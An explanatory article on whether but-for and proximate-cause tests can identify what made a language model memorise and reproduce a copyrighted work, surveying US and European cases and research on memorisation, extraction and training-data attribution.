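# Causation in copyright cases over AI training: can but-for and proximate-cause tests identify what made a model memorise a work?

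## The two legal tests and the steps of training a model

Causation in copyright cases over AI training is the question of what made a trained model reproduce a protected text, and who is legally responsible. The cases mostly concern large language models, which are programs trained on enormous collections of writing to continue text by computing which words are likely to come next. Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. Most of these suits challenge the use of the works for training, but a growing number challenge the output, because a model has produced lyrics or prose that match somebody's work almost word for word.

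When that happens, there is usually more than one possible explanation. The developer may have trained the model on the plaintiff's own text, or on copies that other people had put on the web. The developer may have set up the training in a way that made the model memorise the text unusually well, or a user may have written prompts designed to extract it. US tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including copyright infringement) has two tests for assessing causes like these.

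### But-for cause and proximate cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a two-part definition of causation as the conventional wisdom in torts and criminal law. The first part is the factual question of whether the defendant's conduct made a difference to what happened. The second limits which of those differences the defendant is liable for, and scholars still dispute whether that limit is a matter of fact or of policy.

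The factual part of causation is the but-for test. Its standard modern statement is section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which is not binding until a court adopts it. Under section 26, conduct is a factual cause when "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct" (reprinted in H2O's *Causation in Fact*, a chapter of a free online casebook). To apply the test, a jury imagines the same events without the conduct and decides whether the harm still happens.

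The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted the but-for test for most negligence cases in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). A nurse practitioner had failed to diagnose a patient's pulmonary embolism. A defence expert testified that the disease was already so long established that diagnosing it then would have changed nothing. The jury found the nurse practitioner negligent but also found that her negligence had not caused the patient's later illness or death, so the defendants won.

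But-for causes are necessary conditions, and any event has many of them. H2O's chapter describes *Holmgren v. State Farm*, in which a drunk driver ran a stop sign and hit another car. Her insurer refused to admit that running the stop sign had caused the collision, arguing that the real cause might have been her drinking, inattention or speed. The trial judge penalised the insurer for the refusal, and the appeal court was unsympathetic to its philosophical doubts. All four could have been but-for causes of the crash, because a but-for cause need not be the only one. Courts relax the test for overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house.

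The proximate-cause test narrows this set of conditions. The Restatement uses the term "scope of liability" instead, because the cause nearest in time or space is often not the one that matters. Section 29, reproduced in H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, limits an actor's liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious".

The two tests can give different results, as in an illustration from the Restatement that the Iowa Supreme Court borrowed in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A hunter comes home and hands his loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter's act is a factual cause of the injury because the toe would not have broken without it. But he is not liable for the injury. Handing over the gun was wrongful because the child might shoot somebody, and the broken toe did not come from that risk, since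 an unloaded gun would have done the same damage.

Proximate cause has no one-sentence test as clear as the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual phrases (the harm must not be remote, freakish, coincidental or unforeseeable) and points out that they mean different things in the decided cases. If a later person freely and deliberately brings about the harm, that will often break the causal chain between the earlier actor and the harm. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court treats the whole inquiry as one of "policy and pragmatic judgment", separate from factual cause. An expert's measurements might inform that judgment, for instance by showing what a developer could have foreseen, but they can't replace it.

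### What a copyright plaintiff must prove

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, publishes model jury instructions. Its *17.1 Preliminary Instruction* requires a copyright plaintiff to prove that they own the copyright, that the defendant copied protected elements of the work, and that the defendant caused the infringement. The protected elements are the author's original expression, not the facts or ideas expressed. *17.5 Copyright Infringement* lists only ownership and copying, with a comment that judges may add causation if the parties contest it.

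The plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant meant any harm or was careless. The lawyer Robert Clarida explains in a published lecture, *Looking for “The Person Who Actually Presses the Button”* (2024), that copyright infringement is a strict-liability tort but still requires causation. Several courts call this requirement volitional conduct, which they equate with proximate cause.

The usual standard of proof in a civil case is the preponderance of the evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof* defines as "more probably true than not true". The jury considers all the evidence, whichever side presented it. A plaintiff can therefore win on causation even if the jury still has considerable doubt, and almost every method for tracing a model's behaviour to its data leaves some doubt.

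### How training and generation work

A developer starts with a corpus, the text the model will train on, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a list of numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model, which start with random values. Software uses the weights to calculate, for any stretch of text, the probability of each token that might come next.

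In each step of training, the software takes a batch of text from the corpus, computes the probability that the current weights give to each token that came next, and converts the result into a score called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is near zero when the probability is close to one and rises as the probability falls. The software then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next one. Large models often go through hundreds of thousands of these updates.

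Each training update starts from the weights left by all the earlier updates, and the finished model contains no record of which text changed which weight. A developer who has kept the corpus can check whether it included a given novel, but it is much harder to find out how that novel changed the weights.

The developer also chooses the hyperparameters, which are settings that do not come from the data. They include the number of weights (the model's size), the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights, and the number of passes over the data. Another number, the seed, determines the random elements of the run, including the starting weights and the order in which the texts arrive. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, divide the path from raw data to output into eight stages and argue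 that the choices companies and users make along it may have legal consequences. They also note that some models take months and millions of dollars to train, which affects whether anyone can rerun the process to see what would have happened otherwise.

After training, a user supplies a prompt. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Under sampling, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers vary.

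The chance that sampling yields one exact passage is the product of the chances of its tokens:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

The probability of a run of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the run gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate that if every token has a 90% chance, the model reproduces a run of fifty exactly about 0.5% of the time and a run of a hundred about 0.003% of the time. At 99% per token, it reproduces a run of fifty about 60% of the time.

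The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the losses on a passage's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole passage. Lowering the total loss on a passage is therefore equivalent to raising the probability of reproducing it. Training is designed to lower the loss on its texts. For most texts, the loss stays far too high for a long exact copy to become likely, but for some it falls low enough.

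### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorised a text when its weights hold enough about the text for the model to reproduce it, exactly or nearly. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives a stricter definition, which requires that it be possible to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of one specific piece of training data. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes this definition.

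Regurgitation is the appearance of memorised text in a model's output, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is regurgitation that a user deliberately prompts. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, uses "extraction" more broadly, for any reproduction of memorised text. Cooper's distinction between memorisation, which is a fact about the model, and extraction, which is a fact about its outputs, is the one that matters for causation. The weights can contain a text that the model never outputs, but the model cannot output a text from memory unless training put it there.

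Not every match is evidence of memorisation. Researchers usually require at least fifty tokens, or about thirty-seven words, because shorter matches may be stock phrases that any competent model would produce. The matching text may also have come from the prompt. Cooper points out that if a user types the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel and tells a chatbot to repeat it, the reply is no evidence about the weights.

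Cooper, Lemley and colleagues designed their measurements to avoid such false positives. They gave models fifty tokens from a book, computed the probability that the model would reproduce the next fifty exactly, and counted the passage as extracted only if that probability was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training had ended. In one such novel, no passage reached a ten-trillionth of one per cent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Coincidence is therefore a very poor explanation for the passages that passed the threshold in other books.

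How much a model memorises varies widely from book to book. Using Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, Cooper and colleagues could generate nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the extractable share was below 0.4% in every model they tried. Both books were in the same collection of training texts, so including a book in that collection is not enough to make a model memorise it. Researchers do not fully understand what else it takes.

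### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a large language model on a corpus that contains a novel as a single book file. The corpus also contains a number of web pages where readers have quoted one passage from the novel. The developer makes three passes over the book collection. A user later types the opening words of the passage, and the model completes it word for word, for well over fifty tokens. If the developer repeated the entire training many times, changing only the seed, 80% of the resulting models would complete the passage. Decoding is greedy, so the 80% reflects differences between training runs, not randomness in sampling. The case and its numbers are invented.

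The 80% is the rate at which the passage appears when the file, the quotations and the three passes are all present. The but-for test depends on how often the passage would appear if one of them were missing, which the 80% does not show. So the figure does not prove the plaintiff's case, even though it is well above one half. A real plaintiff would probably not even have the 80%, only one finished model, trained from one seed, that had produced the passage.

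The book file is the obvious candidate for what made the model memorise a passage, but there is evidence that quotations elsewhere in the training data could also be the cause. Phi 4's developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, yet when Cooper and colleagues tested it on one, it still completed a few passages. These were famous quotations within the book, from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which very likely also appeared elsewhere in the model's training data.

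The developer's settings are also possible but-for causes. With a single pass over the books, the loss on the passage might never have fallen far enough for the model to memorise it. A smaller model might not have memorised it either, since the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 memorised much less of the same book than the 70-billion-weight version. The seed is another possible but-for cause, because one run in five fails to memorise the passage well enough to complete it. A different seed might therefore have prevented the model in court from memorising the passage, though it would be strange to hold anyone liable for their choice of seed.

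Without the user's prompt, the passage would not have appeared, and Cooper and colleagues found that prompting a model with longer passages from a book extracts more of its text. The prompt can be a cause of the regurgitation but not of the memorisation, because the user typed it after training had finished and the weights were fixed.

The but-for test applies to a person's conduct, so a court can apply it only to acts, such as including the file in the training data, posting the quotations, choosing three passes over the data, choosing the model's size, setting the random seed or typing the prompt. Several of these acts may be but-for causes at once. The remaining questions are which of them a court would count as the cause of the copied passage and whether anyone can measure it.

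## Where causation matters in a copyright case about a trained model

One lawsuit over a trained model can involve several copies of the same work. The developer copies the work into the corpus, training may leave a copy in the weights, and the model may then output another. Even if the plaintiff proves infringement, the developer can argue fair use, the US defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. If that fails, the court must decide how much the developer owes. Causation can come up at any of these points, but the cause and the effect differ each time.

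Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, a law firm's survey of the decided cases, notes that most courts treat training, the model and its outputs as separate acts, although some have considered arguments that treat them as a single process. Separating them helps with causation, because evidence that one infringes may be irrelevant to the others.

### Copies made for training

In the invented example, the novel is on the developer's servers before training begins. Downloading the file and making further copies to clean and prepare the corpus infringe copyright unless the developer has a defence, even if the model never memorises a word. To prove causation, the plaintiff only has to show that the developer made the copies, which developers rarely dispute. According to Lemley and Cooper, the defendants in the US training cases concede that their training data contained copies and defend those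 copies as fair use.

A group of authors settled *Bartz v. Anthropic* without having to prove that Anthropic's Claude models had memorised anything. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, but he did not extend that ruling to copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites and allegedly kept as a permanent library, including some it had decided not to use for training. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026). The class consisted of authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from particular pirate collections.

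Memorisation matters more in the European Union, where copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns in them. Commercial developers can use the exception unless the owner has opted out. If the exception covers the copies in the training corpus, a plaintiff has to find an infringing copy elsewhere, most obviously in the model's weights.

### Whether the weights are a copy

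Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object from which people can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate a work, with the help of a machine if necessary. If the weights fit that definition, distributing the model could infringe even if no user asked it for the novel. The causal question would then be how the novel got into the weights, which depends on how the developer trained the model, not on any later prompt.

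OpenAI has argued that the prompt explains why ChatGPT reproduces a work. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, citing examples in which ChatGPT had continued a Times article for hundreds of words with only scattered differences. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had probably told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by saying that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough and translated the number into English, you could find that day's Times in it too. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue instead that memorisation happens during training and that regurgitation is only a symptom of it.

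The but-for test helps decide between these views. To read an article off a toothpick, you must already have the article, and any other toothpick would do. With a language model, you can give the article's opening words to a model that never trained on it and see whether it continues them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did something close to this when they tested models on books published after training had ended, and the models had practically no chance of continuing them word for word. When a model does continue a passage word for word, the rest of the passage must therefore come from training, not from the prompt.

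Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that weights contain information about the training data but deny that this makes the model a copy in law. They argue that an encrypted PDF contains as much information as an unencrypted one but is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key. A PDF reader also needs no prior information about a file's contents, whereas researchers who extract text from a model usually supply some of that text, for example by prompting it with passages of *The Great Gatsby* to get others. Haviv and colleagues conclude that memorisation is relevant to copying but neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.

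Their objection is weak for a Harry Potter novel if a model will produce almost all of it from its first few words, since anyone could supply those. It is stronger for a book whose passages appear only when someone types in the fifty tokens before them, because a person who can do that probably owns the book.

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law, and they disclose that Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases. A legal scholar writing on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that tracks AI copyright cases, proposes that plaintiffs should have to produce an infringing output to prove that a model memorised their work, rather than rely on the statistical likelihood that every model memorises something.

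Under a test based on ease of extraction, the plaintiff would have to explain what made the passage easy to extract. Showing that the novel affected the weights would not be enough, since most training texts presumably have some effect. The causes could include the book file, the number of training passes and quotations on other web pages. The random seed matters too, because the same corpus and settings might produce an infringing copy in one run and not in another.

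US courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it memorised, though some have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that if judges find that a model contains a copy of a book, plaintiffs could ask them to order the model destroyed. Lemley told the magazine he was not sure whether a model contains a copy or only instructions for making one on request.

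### The German and English rulings

Two European courts reached opposite answers within a week in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions without web search, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it had answered with recognisable versions. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), holds that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under German law. The text and data mining exception covered copies made to assemble the training data, but not copies that stayed in the model.

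On causation, the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. OpenAI argued that the prompts were to blame, and showed that a user could get a model to output lines from two of the songs with a puzzle of thirteen questions, each answered by one word of the lyrics. The court thought this helped GEMA, because the puzzle led the model to the words one at a time, while GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title.

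The argument from length is weaker for some songs than for others. For "Männer", the match the court relied on was four lines, or fifteen words, well below the fifty tokens researchers usually require. But ChatGPT had produced the song's first four lines when asked about the song, so coincidence is still hard to believe.

LG München I held that it could leave open how memorisation works in detail, though it mentioned that researchers suspect repetition in the training data as a cause. It did not try to find out which copies of the lyrics had caused the memorisation. On this approach, the author in the invented example would not have to separate the effect of the book file from that of the quotations, because both contain the author's words and the developer trained on both. The distinction would matter if the developer had a licence or a defence for only one source.

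A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It had also dropped its claim about outputs. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which Popple and Acton (2026) describe as importing or distributing an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. The judge accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that the model was not an infringing copy because it had never contained a copy of Getty's works. Using infringing copies to make an article does not make the article an infringing copy, according to the law firm Sidley's (2025)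 summary of the ruling.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich court that the models reproduced particular lyrics. Clifford Chance points out that the London court had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any specific work. An English court might well decide differently if it were shown a model reproducing a novel.

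Both cases have gone to appeal. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) lists the OpenAI ruling as still under appeal in August 2026. Getty was due to argue its appeal before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty contends that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy. If Getty wins, English courts might consider how the developer made the model instead of what the model contains, and a plaintiff might not have to prove memorisation.

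### Infringing outputs

A plaintiff who complains about a model's output must show two causal links. The output must derive from the plaintiff's work (copying in fact), and the defendant must be the one who made the copy (volitional conduct). Clifford Chance observes that it can be very difficult to connect an output to one work among billions of training items, especially if several of them depict the same subject. A long word-for-word passage from a novel is easier to trace than a photograph of a famous building.

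The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT had displayed because OpenAI had chosen and prepared the training data, run the training and designed the models, while the prompts had not dictated any content. The court accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an output. It used similar reasoning in July 2026 against Suno, whose model generates music. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that Suno blamed GEMA's complex prompting, but that the court found the prompts simple and open-ended, even though GEMA had repeated some more than a hundred times. That judgment is not final either.

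These rulings cannot rest on the but-for test alone, because a simple prompt is as much a but-for cause of the output as an elaborate one. The judges asked who had determined the content, which is closer to proximate cause. The EU's highest court may soon take up the subject in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

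### Fair use and harm to the market

US courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. The market factor is explicitly causal, because a court has to decide what the developer's use did, or would do, to the market for the plaintiff's book.

A model can harm that market by giving readers the book's text for free. This harm occurs only if the model memorises the text, outputs it to users and thereby replaces sales. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Claude's underlying models kept compressed copies of the books they had trained on. But Anthropic had put filters between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had ever reached a user. So even if the models had memorised the books, regurgitated copies could not have replaced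 any sales.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, the plaintiffs had trouble with an earlier step, showing that the model could reproduce their books. Meta had trained its Llama models to avoid reproducing training texts, and when its expert tried to extract the plaintiffs' books, none of the models produced more than fifty tokens from them. Judge Vincent Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate enough of these books to matter. His finding covered only the plaintiffs' books, so it is consistent with the results of Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, who extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from one Llama model but very little of *Sandman Slim*, by one of the plaintiffs.

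Judge Chhabria thought a different argument, called market dilution, might have won, and it does not require memorisation. On this theory, a model trained on books could flood the market with new books that compete with the originals without copying any of their sentences. Judge Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*, comparing it to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Judge Chhabria replied that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. But the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had offered no evidence of dilution, so Meta won. The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in non-binding guidance in May 2025, while Clifford Chance describes it as largely untested and notes that academic commentators are highly sceptical.

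Dilution needs a different comparison from memorisation. If the developer removed one novel from the corpus, the model would probably write competing novels about as well as before, so no single author could show that their book made the difference. This is less of an obstacle because the Supreme Court, in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Judge Chhabria accordingly suggested comparing the market when developers can copy such books with the market when they cannot. Meta's own experiments measured what batches of books added to its models' abilities, but did not measure any novel's sales.

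Harm can also come from direct competition. Ross Intelligence used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to train a rival research tool. The trial judge rejected fair use mainly because Ross was building a market substitute. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026. Ross's tool was not generative, so the case may not help a novelist much in a suit over a generative model.

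Evidence of memorisation can therefore affect liability for the training copies by weakening the defence. In the Suno case, the Munich court applied US fair use law to training done in the United States, and Bristows reports that the court distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's outputs closely resembled the songs and competed with them.

### Damages and profits

A plaintiff who has proved infringement still has to connect it to a sum of money. Section 504(b) of the US Copyright Act allows an owner to recover the damages they suffered "as a result of the infringement", and any of the infringer's profits "attributable to the infringement" that those damages do not cover. To establish those profits, the owner only has to prove the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer has to prove its expenses and the share of the profit that came from other factors.

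Courts have not let owners use this rule to claim a company's entire revenue. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the clothing chain had published an advertisement showing a designer's eye jewellery without his permission. He relied on the company's total revenue, but the federal appeals court in New York held that he had to show revenue reasonably connected to the infringement. If a publisher puts one infringing poem in an anthology, the court explained, its revenue from hundreds of other titles is irrelevant. The designer could still seek what a licence would have cost.

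The link between infringement and profit is hardest to prove when the infringer used the work for promotion and did not sell it. In *Mackie v. Rieser* (2002), the Seattle Symphony's brochure for a concert series included a collage containing part of a sculptor's work. The Ninth Circuit denied the sculptor a share of the subscription profits because he could only speculate that the picture had persuaded anybody to subscribe. In *Polar Bear v. Timex* (2004), a watchmaker kept using a film company's kayaking footage after the licence expired. The same court accepted a link to sales at trade shows where the footage was playing, but not to higher prices that the film company attributed to the brand's greater prestige.

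For the novelist in the invented example, a lot depends on whether the model itself is a copy. If only the output infringes, the novelist has to connect one regurgitated passage to the developer's subscription income, and will probably fail as the sculptor did. If the weights infringe, the developer has been selling access to an infringing copy, and the model's revenue looks more like the revenue from the anthology. The developer would then have to prove how much of the profit came from the rest of the corpus and from its own engineering. It could surely show that nearly all of the profit did, but it would bear the risk of any uncertainty in measuring the novel's share.

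A claim for the unpaid licence fee avoids most of the causation problem, because the owner lost the fee when the developer used the book without paying, whether or not the model memorised it. Statutory damages avoid the problem completely, because an owner who registered the work in time can choose an award of between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss or profit. The *Bartz* settlement paid about $3,000 a book, four times the statutory minimum.

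The most developed but-for test in intellectual property comes from patent law. A patent owner who claims lost profits must show that they would have made the infringer's sales if there had been no infringement. Under *Panduit v. Stahlin Bros.* (1978), they usually prove four things: demand for the patented product, the absence of acceptable non-infringing substitutes, their own capacity to meet the demand, and the amount of profit they would have made. In *Rite-Hite v. Kelley* (1995), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, added a form of the proximate-cause test by requiring that the loss be reasonably foreseeable.

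The requirement about substitutes is the most useful one for AI cases. In *Grain Processing v. American Maize* (1999), the infringer made a patented food additive. Within two weeks of losing in court, it switched to a process that made a slightly different additive outside the patent, and its customers noticed no difference. The Federal Circuit held that the company could have switched earlier, so the patent owner would not have made the company's sales even without the infringement and could recover only a royalty. An AI developer could similarly argue that, without the novel, it would have bought a licence or trained on other books. A court would then have to compare the real model with the one the developer would actually have built, which may not be the same model with one file missing. The analogy is limited because the *Panduit* test measures the loss from an infringement the owner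 has already proved, while a plaintiff in an AI case may need a but-for test to prove the infringement itself.

| Legal question | Cause | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer infringe by assembling the corpus? | Downloading and copying the work | A copy in the corpus | Whether the developer made the copy; no proof of memorisation |
| Are the weights a copy? | Training on the work, and the settings used | A work that someone can extract from the weights | But-for; US courts have not settled how easy extraction must be |
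| Does the output infringe? | Training on the work; the conduct of developer and user | Protected text in the output | Copying in fact, then volitional conduct or proximate cause |
| Does market harm defeat fair use? | The developer's use, and similar use by others | Lost sales or licences for the work | Comparison of the market with and without such use |
| What are the actual damages? | The infringement | The owner's losses, including an unpaid licence fee | Causal link under section 504(b) |
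| What profits must the infringer hand over? | The infringement | Part of the infringer's profit | Owner links revenue to the infringement; infringer proves other sources |
| What are the statutory damages? | No causal proof of loss needed | No loss or profit needed | An amount within the statutory range |
| What profits did a patent owner lose? | The patent infringement | Sales the owner would have made | But-for, usually under *Panduit*, plus foreseeability |

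## Resemblance as evidence that a work was copied

A plaintiff suing over a model's output must prove copying in fact, but direct evidence is rare. Human copyists usually work in private, and training leaves no record in the weights. Courts therefore infer copying from the resemblance between the two works.

### How courts infer copying

In the leading US case, *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarising several of his songs, and Porter replied that he had never heard them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that a plaintiff can prove copying through the defendant's admission or through circumstantial evidence, usually evidence that the defendant had access to the work. The works must also have similarities, however strong the evidence of access. If there is evidence of access, the jury decides whether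 the similarities are enough to prove copying. Without it, the similarities must be so striking that they rule out independent creation.

Arnstein had little evidence of resemblance. *Complaining Works*, part of GW Law's archive of music copyright cases, describes the songs as sharing only an occasional similar motive, such as four notes that also appear in "Don't Fence Me In".

A defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation. Unlike patent law, copyright protects a person who originates a work even if someone else has already originated the same one, as the Eighth Circuit noted in *Twentieth Century-Fox Film Corp. v. Dieckhaus* (1946). The defendant can also argue that both works drew on a common source. In the Second Circuit's *Heim v. Universal Pictures Co.* (1946), a passage in the defendants' song was identical to one in the plaintiff's. The defendants said that both composers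 had independently used a piece by Dvořák or the older theme behind it, and the plaintiff lost because he had not proved copying.

This is causal reasoning. The jury observes an effect, the resemblance, and has to decide which history produced it. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

strength of the evidence = P(resemblance if the defendant copied) ÷ P(resemblance if the defendant did not copy)

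The likelihood ratio is large only if the resemblance would be unlikely without copying. *Heim* shows why that probability, the ratio's denominator, should not be calculated as if chance were the only alternative to copying. Two composers may be very unlikely to write the same notes by pure chance, but they are much more likely to do so if both know the same piece by Dvořák.

Copying in fact is separate from the later question of whether the defendant took too much protected expression. A defendant who copied only the historical facts in a novel, for example, has not infringed its copyright. Experts may dissect the works to help prove copying, and even an unprotected detail can be good evidence. If a model reproduces a misprint found in only one edition of a novel, that is evidence that the text came from that edition, even though copyright doesn't protect the misprint. For the later question,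 courts often ask whether an ordinary observer would find the two works alike in their overall appeal.

In AI cases, developers often admit access, but access shows only that the model could have learned from the work. A model may memorise almost none of a book in its training data, as happened with *Sandman Slim*. The inference of copying therefore depends on whether resemblance reliably indicates which training texts affected the output.

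### Resemblance and influence in music models

In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on two models that generate music as a sequence of events such as notes, much as a language model generates tokens. They trained one model on 5,000 excerpts of piano performances, mostly classical, and further trained (fine-tuned) an existing model on 28,000 excerpts of pop songs. They then generated 178 pieces with the piano model and 500 with the pop model, and tried to trace each piece back to the training excerpts.

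They defined the influence of an excerpt by leave-one-out retraining:

influence = log-probability of the generated piece under the full model − log-probability under a model retrained without the excerpt

Retraining 28,000 times would have been impractical, so the researchers removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model without each subset, and measured how far the log-probability fell. To test a method of scoring excerpts, they added up its scores within each subset and checked whether removing subsets with higher totals caused larger drops. They reported this as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

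The researchers measured similarity with MERT, CLAP and percent melodic identity (PMI). MERT and CLAP are neural networks that summarise a recording as a list of numbers, which software can compare with the list for another recording. PMI lines up two melodies and counts the matching notes. For comparison, the researchers also tried two methods of training data attribution, TRAK and LoGra. These estimate influence from a trained model's gradients, which describe how each training example would change the model's weights.

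| Method | Basis of the score | Correlation with retraining, piano | Correlation with retraining, pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| CLAP | Similarity of sound | Not reported | 0.014 |
| MERT | Similarity of sound | Not reported | 0.016 |
| PMI | Similarity of melody | Not reported | 0.068 |
| TRAK | Gradients | 0.301 | 0.366 |
| LoGra | Gradients | 0.354 | 0.410 |

The similarity measures did barely better than random scores. Deng and colleagues conclude that similarity does not predict causal influence and is a poor basis for paying royalties to musicians.

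This result is weaker evidence against the courts' method than it seems. A large random subset contains many excerpts that are slightly similar to the output, and their combined scores can outweigh the score of one nearly identical excerpt. A similarity measure could therefore be very good at identifying a copied song and still do badly on this test. When the researchers ranked individual excerpts by average LoGra score, the few highest-ranked excerpts were much more similar to the generated music than the rest on all three measures.

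However, the excerpts at the bottom of the ranking were also more similar than average to the generated music, most clearly on MERT. Their scores were negative, meaning that removing them should have made that music more likely. If that is right, a piece can closely resemble an output that it made less likely. But the ranking relied on LoGra rather than retraining, and with a correlation of only 0.41, the score for any one excerpt could be well off.

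Fifteen college students rated the similarity of pairs of generated and training pieces on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed well with MERT's and were also highest for the excerpts at the top and bottom of the LoGra ranking.

The researchers also looked for what they call hidden influencers, excerpts with high LoGra scores that did not sound like the output. Removing these excerpts and retraining reduced the model's likelihood of generating the same music more than removing an equal number at random. Resemblance therefore misses some real causes. This is a serious problem for a royalty scheme based on resemblance, which would leave those musicians unpaid. It is a smaller problem for a court deciding whether an output infringes, because a musician has no claim over an output that does not resemble their song, however much the song influenced it.

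### Tracing facts in language models

Researchers have run similar comparisons on language models, using facts instead of songs. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) asked an 8-billion-weight model to complete sentences such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". They then searched all 365 million passages of its training data for the source of each answer, using two main methods. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. TrackStar, the researchers' own method, ranks them by gradients.

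BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 85% of the queries, compared with 52% for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages affected the model more. When the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. Many influential passages did not state the fact. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye had died, the top passage was about a Californian professor whose first name was Alemayehu. The model may have been guessing an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name.

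One extra training step is a poor substitute for retraining, particularly for memorised text. If the loss on a passage is already near zero, another step on it barely changes the model, so the passage could get a low score even if it is the whole reason the model memorised those words. Chang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with very common facts, which the model had learned early in training.

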